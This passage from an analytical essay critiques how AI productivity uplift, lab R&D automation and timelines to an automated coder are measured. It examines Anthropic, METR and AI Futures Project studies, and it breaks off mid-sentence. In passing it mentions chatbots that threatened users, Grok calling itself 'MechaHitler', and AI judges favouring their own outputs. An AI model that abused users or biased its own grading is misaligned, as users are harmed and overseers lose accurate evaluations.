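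Anthropic describes Claude's estimates as only slightly worse than the developers'. That is fair for the rank correlation, which measures how well an estimator orders the tickets. The correlation of logarithms also reflects how far apart the tickets are, and the gap on that measure is large. Squaring this correlation shows that the developers' estimates accounted for about 45% of the variation in recorded times and Claude's for about 21%. But the developers had the advantage of knowing the code, while Claude saw only each ticket's title and description. The developers may also have paced their work to fit their own estimates.

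Claude's estimates were compressed, like the guesses that Liu and colleagues collected. Claude overestimated short tickets and underestimated long ones. Some compression is reasonable when an estimator has little information, because the best guess for an unfamiliar ticket is close to the average. But compression can make different kinds of work look closer in length than they are. In Anthropic's results, management tasks average two hours and food preparation tasks about half an hour, and the true gap may be wider.

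Compression could even make the time savings look too small. Each saving is the ratio of a long time without AI to a short time with it, so if Claude's estimates covered only half the true range on a logarithmic scale, a true ratio of 25 would appear as 5. The tickets can't show whether this happens, because they test only one of the two estimates.

The correlations don't show whether Claude's time estimates are right on average. Take a task that Claude estimates at 84 minutes without AI and 17 minutes with it, a saving of 80%. If all its estimates of unaided time were three times too long, the task would really take 28 minutes without AI and the saving would be about 40%, but every correlation in the table would stay the same. Anthropic also checked the average level and found that Claude tends to overestimate, so it concludes that real tasks may be slightly shorter than it reports. The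 size of that error on the tickets would be more useful than the correlations, because the productivity calculation depends on it directly.

A correction based on software tickets might not suit other work, and software developers account for only 19% of the estimated national gain. Software projects publish large numbers of tickets, some with times attached. Lawyers and teachers rarely publish anything similar, so Claude probably had less data on how long their tasks take. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude estimated that users completed curriculum development work in 11 minutes that would otherwise have taken 4.5 hours, a saving of 96%. The software tickets provide no evidence about either estimate.

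The lack of data outside software also makes one of Anthropic's economic findings hard to interpret. Across occupational groups, Anthropic found a correlation of 0.8 between average wages and the estimated length of the tasks people bring to Claude. It takes this as a sign of Claude's strength in complex knowledge work. But Claude may estimate longer times for the work of managers and lawyers than for the work of cooks whatever the true times are, which would produce much the same correlation. Timing a few dozen tasks in each of several occupations would show which explanation is right.

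### METR's study of its own staff

In February 2026, METR published a smaller study with a better measurement of the time spent with AI. The study covered 5,305 sessions in which seven METR technical staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during January. To find how long people had worked, METR divided each day into ten-minute windows and counted those in which they typed at least one message. If someone was running several sessions at once, each window counted only once.

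The time without AI was still an estimate. OpenAI's GPT-4o summarised the sessions, and GPT-5 estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would need to produce the successful parts. METR told GPT-5 to leave out failed or abandoned work, time spent setting up the AI tools, and bugs that only an AI system would have introduced. These exclusions matter because an AI system can generate a lot of material that nobody would have produced by hand. For the seven people, the estimated time was about 1.5 to 13 times the actual time.

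METR compared GPT-5's estimates with 34 human ones. Four staff members estimated how long 26 of their own sessions would have taken without AI, and one estimated another eight from the finished code and the descriptions of the problems. The logarithms of the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.83, and GPT-5's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of the human ones.

GPT-5's 0.83 and the 0.46 that Claude achieved on the tickets measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that GPT-5 is the better estimator. Claude saw a ticket before the work began, and Anthropic compared its estimate with a recorded time. GPT-5 saw the completed work, and METR had only another estimate to compare with its answer. Nobody did the 34 tasks without AI, so the time they would have taken is unknown.

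A little algebra shows why agreement with human guesses can be misleading. If GPT-5's errors were unrelated to the human errors, then

$$r(\text{GPT-5, human}) = r(\text{GPT-5, truth})\times r(\text{human, truth})$$

If METR's staff estimated only as well as the ticket developers, whose estimates had a correlation of 0.67 with the truth, then even perfect estimates from GPT-5 would have a correlation of only 0.67 with the staff's. METR found 0.83. The staff may have estimated better than the developers, which is plausible because they had seen the finished work. Or GPT-5 and the staff may have made some of the same mistakes, such as assuming that long code took a long time to write. Chance could also explain some of the difference, since with only 34 cases the 95% range for the correlation runs from about 0.68 to 0.91.

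METR also found that the number of lines of code one staff member committed each day accounted for about 46% of the variation in GPT-5's daily time estimates. GPT-5 could see the code changes when making its estimates, which weakens this result as a check on their accuracy. If GPT-5 based its estimates mostly on the amount of code, they would have correlated with lines of code even if the amount of code were a poor guide to time.

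The comparison with people was more informative about the average. GPT-5 gave longer times than the humans in most of the 34 cases, which would make the factors too high. METR also asked several staff members at the end of the day how much Claude Code had sped up their work, and all their answers were below the factor calculated from the sessions. METR therefore treats its factors as a soft upper limit on the real gain.

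Even an accurate factor of 13 would not mean that someone was 13 times as productive, because people also spend time on work that AI does not speed up. If a researcher spends four hours on work that Claude Code speeds up fourfold and four hours in meetings, the day's output would have taken 20 hours without AI, so the overall gain is a factor of 2.5. People also use AI for things they would otherwise skip. One person estimated times for eight pieces of work from the finished code. Without AI, that person would have skipped about three and a half of them, which made up about 47% of the estimated time.

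### When the estimator changes

Estimator drift is a change in an estimator that looks like a change in the thing it estimates. Anthropic plans to repeat its measurements to see whether people bring longer tasks to Claude over time. If a new version of Claude estimates longer times than the old one for the same work, tasks will appear to get longer even if nobody's behaviour has changed.

Suppose the old version puts the average task in last year's conversations at 84 minutes, and the new version puts the average task in this year's at 126 minutes. Tasks seem to be 50% longer. An analyst can test this by having the new version read last year's conversations too. If it puts them at 105 minutes, the increase splits into two parts:

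$$\frac{126}{84}=\frac{126}{105}\times\frac{105}{84}=1.2\times1.25$$

By the new version's estimates, the tasks became 20% longer, and the other 25% came from changing the estimator. She could instead use the unchanged old version to estimate task lengths in both years' conversations. Using both methods is better, because the two versions may give different estimates of how much tasks have grown. The old version's estimates may be especially poor for kinds of work that were rare when Anthropic trained it.

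Rescoring requires the analyst to keep the old conversations, or a sample whose owners consented, and Anthropic to keep the old version running. It also can't detect an error that never changes, such as always doubling the true time.

Measured results can drift because the estimator improves. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimates correlated better with the recorded ticket times than Claude Sonnet 4's did, and it expects further gains. A better estimator will probably compress the range of times less, so it will give longer estimates for long tasks and shorter ones for short tasks. Measured growth in long tasks could therefore come from better estimates. The published comparison of the two models covers only correlation, so it doesn't show whether Sonnet 4.5's estimates are longer on average.

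Each new version of Claude therefore needs its own check. Anthropic's next large report on Claude's use, from early 2026, again relied on Claude to estimate how long tasks take with and without AI. According to UNLEASH (2026), a publication for human resources managers, the report describes this method as one "which we validated in previous work". Anthropic presented the new data as a basis for revising its estimates of Claude's effect on the economy. The earlier validation supports such revisions only for versions of Claude whose time estimates are similar to Sonnet 4.5's, and mainly for software tasks.

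### Anthropic's index of automated research

In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing an estimate of how much of its own AI research Claude does. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the estimate alongside data on how Anthropic oversees AI agents and allocates its computing power. Epoch AI has argued that researchers long relied on rough proxies, such as training compute and time horizons, because the automation of AI research is hard to measure. A direct estimate from inside a leading developer is therefore valuable if the ratings behind it are sound.

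The index uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, level 0 means AI plays no part and level 5 means it works with no human involved. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of the research work in February 2026 and 26% in August, and none of the work reached level 5.

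Anthropic built the index from internal records, including Slack messages, and used its own AI systems to rate the work. The ratings could drift for the reason just described, and the boundary between levels 3 and 4 makes the index sensitive to small changes. Suppose Claude's independence across tasks follows a bell curve. If the AI ratings rose by a quarter of a standard deviation without any change in the work, the index would show 26% when the true figure was 19%. Turning 1% into 26% this way would require the ratings to rise by about 1.7 standard deviations. Drift could distort the August figure considerably, but it is unlikely to account for the whole rise.

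A change in the records is harder to rule out. A Slack message such as "Claude fixed the data pipeline" barely shows how closely someone directed the fix. If staff got used to describing work this way between February and August, or if AI agents wrote more of the records, even an unchanged rater would rate more work as led by Claude. The obvious check is to take a random sample of the tasks and have the people who did them rate them without seeing the AI ratings. Rescoring February's records with August's raters would not detect a change in how the records were written.

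Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. The safeguard Anthropic describes in its announcement is a plan to bring in independent evaluators from several organisations, who would have access to internal data and monitor measurements like these. This could provide a real check on the ratings, but it was still a plan when Anthropic published the 26% figure.

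In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which it had extensive access to the company. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't retrace much of the reasoning. Some of the published evidence came from Anthropic's employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that those using the company's most capable internal system said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what staff had reported for an earlier system a few months before.

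These answers point in the same direction as the index and didn't come from an AI rater, but they are still guesses, because nobody did the same work without AI. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes several measures that need no AI rater. A company could report how many researchers it employs, how it divides its computing power, how its researchers spend their time, and what share of its research spending goes on capital instead of staff. If Claude now leads a quarter of the work, researchers should be spending less time doing experiments and more time assigning and reviewing them. Time-tracking software could show whether they are. Each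 of these measures can change for other reasons, so Chan and colleagues recommend using several together.

### Judges that favour their own work

When an AI system grades answers, its grades are another input, and they may be biased towards its own answers. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could often tell their own summaries from those of other writers. They also found that training systems to do this better increased the systems' bias towards their own summaries.

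A preference for its own answers doesn't prove that a judge is biased, because its answers may really be better. Suppose two AI systems, A and B, each grade both sets of answers. A puts itself 8 points ahead, and B puts itself 2 points ahead. If $q$ is A's true lead and $f_A$ and $f_B$ are the points each judge adds to its own answers, then

$$q+f_A=8,\qquad q-f_B=-2$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $f_A+f_B=10$, but the grades don't show how much of this total bias is A's and how much is B's. If all of it is A's, B is really 2 points better, and if all of it is B's, A is 8 points better. Averaging the two verdicts gives A a lead of 3 points, which is right only if the biases are equal. Questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems or code that must pass a test, would give $q$ directly.

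Using a judge from another company is a common precaution, and it removes the most direct form of the bias. In METR's study, OpenAI's GPT-5 judged sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code, but it still gave longer times than people did in most cases. METR's explanations include that GPT-5 tended to count a task as successful when the user left without complaining, and that it could not detect when a later session undid the work. Another company's system could easily make both mistakes when judging the same session.

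### Labels checked against automatic records

A later Anthropic study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), used an AI system to describe the work of the company's own users, and those descriptions could be checked against data from outside that system. A classifier read about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and assigned each session one of nine labels, such as building something new, fixing something broken or analysing data. Claude Code's telemetry also records whether a session added or deleted any lines of code. More than 90% of the sessions that the classifier labelled as creating or modifying code had added or deleted lines.

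This is a better check than asking the classifier again with a different prompt. The software records changes to the code without interpreting the conversation, so a classifier that mistook talk about code for coding would have disagreed with it often. The strength of the evidence also depends on how many of the sessions with other labels changed code. If only 30% did, the 90% figure would show that the labels carry a lot of information, but if 85% did, a classifier could have scored nearly as well by labelling sessions at random.

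The telemetry can't confirm every label. Anthropic found that the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% over the seven months. Building and fixing both change lines of code, so a classifier that confused the two could pass the telemetry check and still get this trend wrong. The estimated value of the average session rose by 27% over the same period. Anthropic calibrated these estimates against real freelance job postings, but it calls the estimates coarse and uses them mainly for comparisons over time. Estimator drift could distort those comparisons unless the same version of the estimator rated every month's sessions.

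Success is harder to verify because Anthropic can't see what users did with the results, so it used two measures. For the looser one, the classifier judged from the conversation whether the user had succeeded. For the stricter one, "verified success", it also had to find hard evidence, such as passing tests or code that the user had committed to the project. For users whom the classifier rated as novices, 77% of sessions were at least partly successful, but only 15% were verified successes. For users rated intermediate or higher, the figures were 91–92% and 28–33%. A session without hard evidence may still have succeeded, but the gap shows how much of the apparent success depends on the classifier's judgement alone.

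Anthropic concludes that people who know their subject get more out of Claude Code. That seems likely, but the ratings of expertise and success come from the same conversation. The classifier judged expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, and a session that goes well may make its user look more expert. Anthropic compared sessions of the same kind, value and month, but this doesn't remove the shared error, which arises within each session. The stricter measure of success helps, since passing tests are less open to interpretation than a satisfied tone. Anthropic could measure expertise completely separately from success by giving a sample of users a short quiz on their subject before they start.

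## Forecasts graded with the forecasters' own estimates

Grading a forecast requires a figure for what happened. Some of these figures, such as a company's revenue, come from someone other than the forecasters. Others, such as uplift, have not been measured well, so forecasters who grade themselves may use their own estimates instead. The grade then partly compares their earlier beliefs with their later ones.

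The best-documented example is AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the scenario, AI systems automate coding and then become superintelligent during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) put progress in 2025 at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. Six months later, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at 70 to 90%.

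### The pace multiplier

A pace multiplier of 1 means that a quantity is changing as fast as the scenario predicted, and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April 2025. The scenario predicted that a leading company would reach $500 billion in June, and OpenAI reached it in October. Growth that was predicted to take two months took six, so the pace was about 0.33. AI 2027 also predicted that the best result on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, which is 2.5 of the predicted 13 points, or a pace of 0.19.

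The graders averaged such figures within categories and then across them, which gave 58 to 66% depending on the method. Weighting all 15 predictions equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The graders rejected these higher figures because seven of the 15 predictions concern compute, which they consider less central than capability. That is a sensible reason, but the choice affects when takeoff, the period from automated coding to superintelligence, would begin. In the scenario, it begins about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would begin after 32 months, in December 2027, rather than in May 2027 at 84%.

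The group expects growth in compute and staff to slow, so it adjusted the dates from this simple extrapolation using its own forecasting model, the AI Futures Model. This moved the predicted takeoff from between late 2027 and mid-2029 to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The later dates therefore depend on the forecasters' assumptions as well as on the grades.

### Who determined the outcomes

| Item | Prediction | Outcome used in the grade | Who determined the outcome |
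|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | OpenAI |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | Investors |
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | The benchmark's tests |
| 80% time horizon | A path from the group's April 2025 forecasting model | METR's results | METR |
| Uplift in AI software research | 1.9 by the end of 2026 | A best guess | The forecasters |
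| Largest training run | Continued growth | Probably nothing much larger than GPT-4.5 | The forecasters |

The forecasters had no control over the first three outcomes. Revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, and the other two were well behind. The size of the largest training run is much less certain, and the graders say they can't rule out a run larger than GPT-4.5's.

The group also graded the scenario's descriptions and found most of them on pace. These grades leave more room for discretion, although a commitment written in advance can reduce it. AI 2027 predicted that there would be no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when chatbots threatened or abused users. In July 2025, xAI's Grok called itself "MechaHitler". A footnote in the original scenario had limited the prediction to behaviour that users did not deliberately prompt, so the graders could not have invented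 that exception after the incident. Grok's behaviour was partly prompted, and the graders left the question open.

### Two grades for one time-horizon trend

The AI Futures Project compared time horizons measured by METR with its own predicted path. Progress was at 1.04 times the predicted pace when compared with a central path from the project's April 2025 forecasting model, and at 0.66 times when compared with the path in its originally published graph, which contained an error.

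Both grades use the same AI systems, tasks and human times, so the difference between "slightly ahead" and "a third behind" comes entirely from the prediction. The 0.66 is the fairer grade for what readers saw in 2025, and the 1.04 is more useful for judging the forecasting model. The 1.04 still depends partly on a choice, because the forecasting model produces many paths and AI Futures Project picked a central one from those that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027. The group published both grades and explained the error, so readers can choose between them. If it had published only the higher grade, nobody could have told from METR's data that a lower one was possible.

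### Lowering an old estimate lowers the grade

Uplift fell furthest behind the forecast, at about 17% of the predicted pace. Most of the shortfall arose because, by early 2026, the forecasters thought they had overestimated uplift in early 2025. Their new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the start of the scenario.

Suppose forecasters estimate uplift at 1.3 today and predict 1.5 in a year. A year later, they revise the starting estimate to 1.1 and put current uplift at 1.3. By the new estimates, uplift has grown by 0.2, as they predicted. But if they measure growth from the original estimate, uplift hasn't grown at all, and the forecast's grade is 0 instead of 1.

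Circularity in a self-graded forecast can therefore make the forecasters look worse. The low uplift grade is informative about the level of uplift, which was behind the scenario if the new estimates are right. But it is weak evidence that uplift grew slowly, because that depends on two guesses by the same people. If the overall 65% were a simple average of five categories, raising the uplift grade from 0.17 to 1 would increase it to 82%.

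Changing the list of graded items can have a similar effect. For the August grading, Lifland and colleagues dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 compute predictions, and they estimated uplift separately for public and internal AI systems. Removing old predictions makes sense for judging the current pace, but dropping a benchmark grade of 0.19 from the same five-category average would raise it from 65% to 77% without any change in AI. The rise from 65% to 70–90% therefore doesn't measure acceleration. The largest error was in the forecast of public attention to AI, and the August graders wondered whether they should have chosen a different measure of it. They may be right, but switching measures after a bad result would reveal little about the accuracy of the original forecast.

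### METR's randomised trials

The best way to measure uplift is to compare work done with and without AI. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) did this with 16 developers working on large software projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each of the 246 tasks to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

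The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Economists had predicted a 39% reduction, and machine learning experts 38%. The measured speed factor was $1/1.19$, or 0.84, while the developers' later estimate corresponds to $1/0.80$, or 1.25, so they overestimated the factor by about 50%.

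The trial still relied on self-reports, because the developers recorded how long each task took. But they didn't have to estimate how long a task would have taken without AI, because the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI provided that comparison. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Several of these were specific to the setting, so the result is weak evidence about beginners or unfamiliar code.

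METR began a larger trial in August 2025, covering 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). For the ten developers from the first trial, AI cut task times by 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the 47 new developers, the reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Neither result rules out a small slowdown.

METR doesn't trust these figures, because developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One developer finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made it harder to keep people. METR considers the results a likely lower bound.

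Withholding tasks can hide much of AI's benefit. If half of a set of equally long tasks take 50% less time with AI and the other half take the same time, the average saving is 25%. If developers withhold half of the tasks that AI helps with, the saving in the trial falls to about 17%. This problem gets worse as AI improves, because people withhold more tasks as the expected saving grows. METR could assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, which would stop people from choosing tasks by condition, but even more of the keenest AI users would then stay away from the trial.

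### What staff report

Surveys avoid that problem because nobody has to give up AI, but the answers are guesses. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025. On average, they reported a productivity gain of 50% and recalled a gain of 20% a year earlier. The responses weren't anonymous, and people enthusiastic about Claude may have been more likely to answer.

By April 2026, the reported gain was much larger. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the system's capabilities and risks, Anthropic cites a staff survey in which the geometric mean estimate was that AI made people about 4 times as productive as they would be without it. METR (2026) describes this survey as a poll of 130 people on Slack. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that Anthropic didn't publish the question. A factor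 of 4 could mean that current tasks would take four times as long without AI, or that AI is as useful as everyone working four times as fast at everything, including meetings. The second claim is much stronger, and the Redwood author's low-confidence guess for it is 1.55. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also considers the 4 probably too high.

METR tried to separate these meanings in its own survey. Between February and April 2026, it asked 349 technical workers how much AI had increased the value of their work and, separately, their speed. The median answer for speed was 3x, and the medians for three questions about value were between 1.4x and 2x. METR staff gave the lowest values of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. Respondents put their uplift in March 2025 at 1.3x, although the trial was finding a slowdown among experienced developers at around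 that time. METR checked the answers against one another and found them broadly consistent, but this check would not detect a shared tendency to overestimate. METR also read all seven responses with at least two value estimates of 10x or more. It could see public results for two of these respondents and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

Kwa (2026) starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic assumptions imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output. This evidence comes from records instead of memory, but the assumption that the new code is as concise is doubtful. Becker and colleagues had warned that AI can lead people to write longer code that does the same thing. If the new code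 were twice as long as it needed to be, the eightfold increase would shrink to fourfold. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

| Source | Evidence | Estimated factor |
|---|---|---:|
| Becker and colleagues | Trial, early 2025 | 0.84 |
| Becker and colleagues | The same developers' beliefs | 1.25 |
| METR | Later trial, original developers | 1.22 |
| METR | Later trial, new developers | 1.04 |
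| Anthropic | Staff survey, August 2025 | 1.5 |
| METR | Survey, early 2026 (value) | 1.4–2 |
| METR | Survey, early 2026 (speed) | 3 |
| Anthropic | Staff survey, April 2026 | 4 |
| Kwa | Amount of merged code, 2026 | More than 2 |

These estimates cover different people, tools and definitions, so averaging them would make little sense. Given these estimates, a forecaster can choose almost any value between 1 and 4 for early 2026.

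Even an agreed uplift wouldn't settle how much faster AI is improving, because research also needs computing power for experiments. Anthropic concludes that its staff's factor of 4 speeds up overall progress by less than 2, and that reaching 2 would take an uplift about ten times as large. Redwood Research disagrees. Its rough formula for a labour speed-up of $L$ is

$$\text{progress multiplier}\approx\tfrac{2}{3}L^{0.55}+\tfrac{1}{3}$$

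The final third represents progress from larger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect. Progress is about 1.75 times as fast when $L=4$ and twice as fast when $L$ is about 5.3. With an exponent of 0.3 or 0.7, both of which the author finds somewhat plausible, progress would be 1.3 or 2.1 times as fast when $L=4$. The result therefore depends on the exponent as well as $L$, and nobody has measured either well.

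### Three ways to date an automated coder

The AI Futures Model forecasts several milestones, including the Automated Coder. This is an AI system so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues used three methods to estimate when it would arrive.

In the original method, the forecasters choose the time horizon they think an Automated Coder would have and calculate how much effective compute it would take to reach it. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo cut his required 80% horizon from three years of work to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his estimated doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the forecast date forward by more than six months.

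Another method uses coding uplift and now gets the most weight. In its simplest form, the gain from AI, meaning uplift minus 1, doubles at a constant rate. If $U$ is today's uplift, $U_{AC}$ is the uplift of an Automated Coder and $d$ is the doubling time in months, the wait is

$$d\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{U_{AC}-1}{U-1}\right)$$

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months. These put the Automated Coder about 21 months away, around May 2028. With today's uplift at 1.55, the wait would be about 25 months, and with 4 it would be 13.

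The doubling time matters even more, and it comes largely from Anthropic's staff surveys. A rise from 1.25 to 4 in seven months means the gain doubled about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was above the long-term trend of Anthropic's internal capability index. They argue that overestimates by staff don't matter much for the trend unless the bias grew, but it could have grown. If the 1.25 was accurate and the true value in April was 1.55, the gain doubled only about every six months, even before the forecasters' adjustment. Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of five months partly because Eli Lifland and another researcher whose judgement he respects thought growth was slower than the surveys suggested.

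In the remaining method, the forecasters fit a curve relating the leading AI company's annualised revenue to capability, extend it, and guess how much revenue a company would have when it first builds an Automated Coder. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. If the score rises 15 points a year, a guess ten times larger would delay the forecast date by a year.

Kokotajlo was struck that the methods gave almost the same answer "independently". He says he guessed the parameters without working out the dates in his head, and he takes the agreement as some reason to be more confident.

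### What the three methods share

The agreement between the methods has some value because they start from different data. METR's tests, Anthropic's surveys and companies' revenue could have produced very different dates. But each method estimates the capability level at which an Automated Coder appears, and all of them then take the date from the same forecast of effective compute.

Expressing capability in ECI points doesn't add a separate forecast. The AI Futures Model defines its ECI as a rescaling of the logarithm of effective compute, $E$:

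$$\text{ECI}(t)=161+15\times\frac{\log E(t)-\log E_{\text{now}}}{g}$$

Here $g$ is the current yearly growth in $\log E$. The formula gives an index of 161 today and a current growth rate of 15 points a year. Both numbers come from real results, but all future values come from the forecast of effective compute.

An error in that forecast would move all three dates together. Suppose the methods put an Automated Coder at 186, 187 and 188 points. At 15 points a year, the dates are 20, 21 and 22 months away. If growth slows immediately to 10 points a year, they are 30, 31 and 32 months away. The methods agree almost equally well in both cases, so by the ratio test their agreement is no evidence that the growth forecast is right.

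Lifland and colleagues fixed an error in a shared part of the forecasting model. The model had assumed that AI was not already contributing to current progress, so it underestimated how long it would take to develop an Automated Coder. Comparing methods that all used the faulty calculation would probably not have revealed the error.

The forecasters also chose the parameters. Kokotajlo's forecast in April was mid-2028, and his uplift parameters imply about the same date. This could be a coincidence, or both could reflect the same general sense of how fast AI is moving. The forecasters say they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. They also say they tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, except that Lifland saw the results of the simple uplift calculation before setting his own uplift parameters.

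This precaution prevents the most obvious problem, adjusting a parameter until the date looks right, but it can't remove the influence of a forecast that someone already holds. It would be better for different people to choose the parameters for each method without knowing one another's forecasts, and for someone else to calculate the dates.

A simple calculation gives an idea of how much three agreeing methods might add. Suppose the shared forecast has a typical error of 10 months, and each method has a separate error of 6 months. One method then has a total error of $\sqrt{10^2+6^2}$, or 11.7 months. Averaging all three gives

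$$\sqrt{10^2+\frac{6^2}{3}}\approx10.6\text{ months}$$

If the errors were fully independent, the average would have an error of only 6.7 months. These error sizes are invented, but some shared error is certain, and close agreement can't show how large it is. Kokotajlo's small increase in confidence is therefore easier to defend than the use of the word "independently".

His co-authors were more cautious about the forecasting model as a whole. Lifland moved his forecast later to allow for unknown mistakes. He noted that an earlier model had predicted a similar milestone for December 2028 when his own median was 2030. Brendan Halstead lowered the model's 70% probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

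Kokotajlo also compared the three dates with a fourth, based on the grading of AI 2027. An Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, or in early 2028 at 60%. He called this another interesting convergence. But 60% is outside the 70 to 90% range that he and his colleagues had just reported, and 75% gives a date well before the one from his uplift parameters. The grading also includes uplift estimates by the same forecasters, so it isn't fully independent.

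### A new estimate in November

The forecasts changed considerably three months later. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used these estimates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher, a more advanced milestone, would arrive before 2029. By November, all the authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI development.

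The outside estimate was an improvement because the forecasters no longer graded this item with their own guess. But METR said it wouldn't be surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3. If AI accounted for 80% of that on a logarithmic scale, its contribution could be from 1.2 to 2.4, which gives the "five months ahead" figure a correspondingly wide range. METR's estimate is also a judgement based partly on reports from Anthropic staff, so it may share some errors with the surveys behind the uplift method.

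The February uplift grade and the November comparison don't measure quite the same thing, because speeding up research staff doesn't speed up overall progress by the same factor. Still, the forecasters had rated uplift as their worst item, and now they had evidence that AI's contribution was ahead of schedule. Unless AI's contribution grew very quickly during 2026, either METR's estimate is too high or the forecasters' earlier estimates were too low.

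### A survey graded with other people's numbers

The 2025 survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI trends, avoided much of this difficulty. Its 421 respondents forecast results for the end of the year, and almost all of the outcomes came from organisations other than the forecasters. Epoch AI analysed the results together with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The last column below applies the pace calculation from earlier to the published figures, starting from the best scores after OpenAI announced its o3 system:

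| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Outcome | Pace |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.56 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.74 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.35 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.04 |

The median pace is 1.06, so on benchmarks these forecasters were about right overall, with sizeable errors in both directions. They were much further off on revenue, partly because the survey gave them an out-of-date starting figure. Their median forecast for the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion a year, and the result was $30.4 billion. They also expected about three times as much public concern about AI as there turned out to be.

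The respondents were not representative. Most had limited professional experience, and half expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030. But these beliefs couldn't affect how an AI system scored on Cybench, so the survey could show where the respondents were wrong.

Some outcomes still involved judgement. The RE-Bench result came from a Gemini 3 Pro evaluation that covered only five of the seven tasks, and a stronger AI system might have done better. OpenAI decided whether its own systems had reached higher risk levels, and it dropped one of the four risk categories during the year. The survey also had no question about uplift, the quantity the AI Futures Model now relies on most.

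## Acceleration measured against a trend from the same index

If AI is speeding up AI research, new AI systems should improve on old ones faster than they used to. Anthropic looks for this in its own systems' scores, so it doesn't have to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. But the new systems' scores and the trend they are compared against come from the same capability index, so an error in the index can look like acceleration.

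The result matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for automated research. An AI system crosses it if it can replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically accelerates AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Anthropic used to rely on a set of research tasks, because a system that failed them was clearly below the threshold. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, recent systems do so well on those tasks that the results can no longer show that a system is below the threshold.

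### The slope ratio

Anthropic fits its own version of the ECI, called the AECI, to about 300 AI systems, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. It then plots its own systems' scores against time, keeping only those that set a new record. It picks one system as the breakpoint, fits one line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it, and calculates

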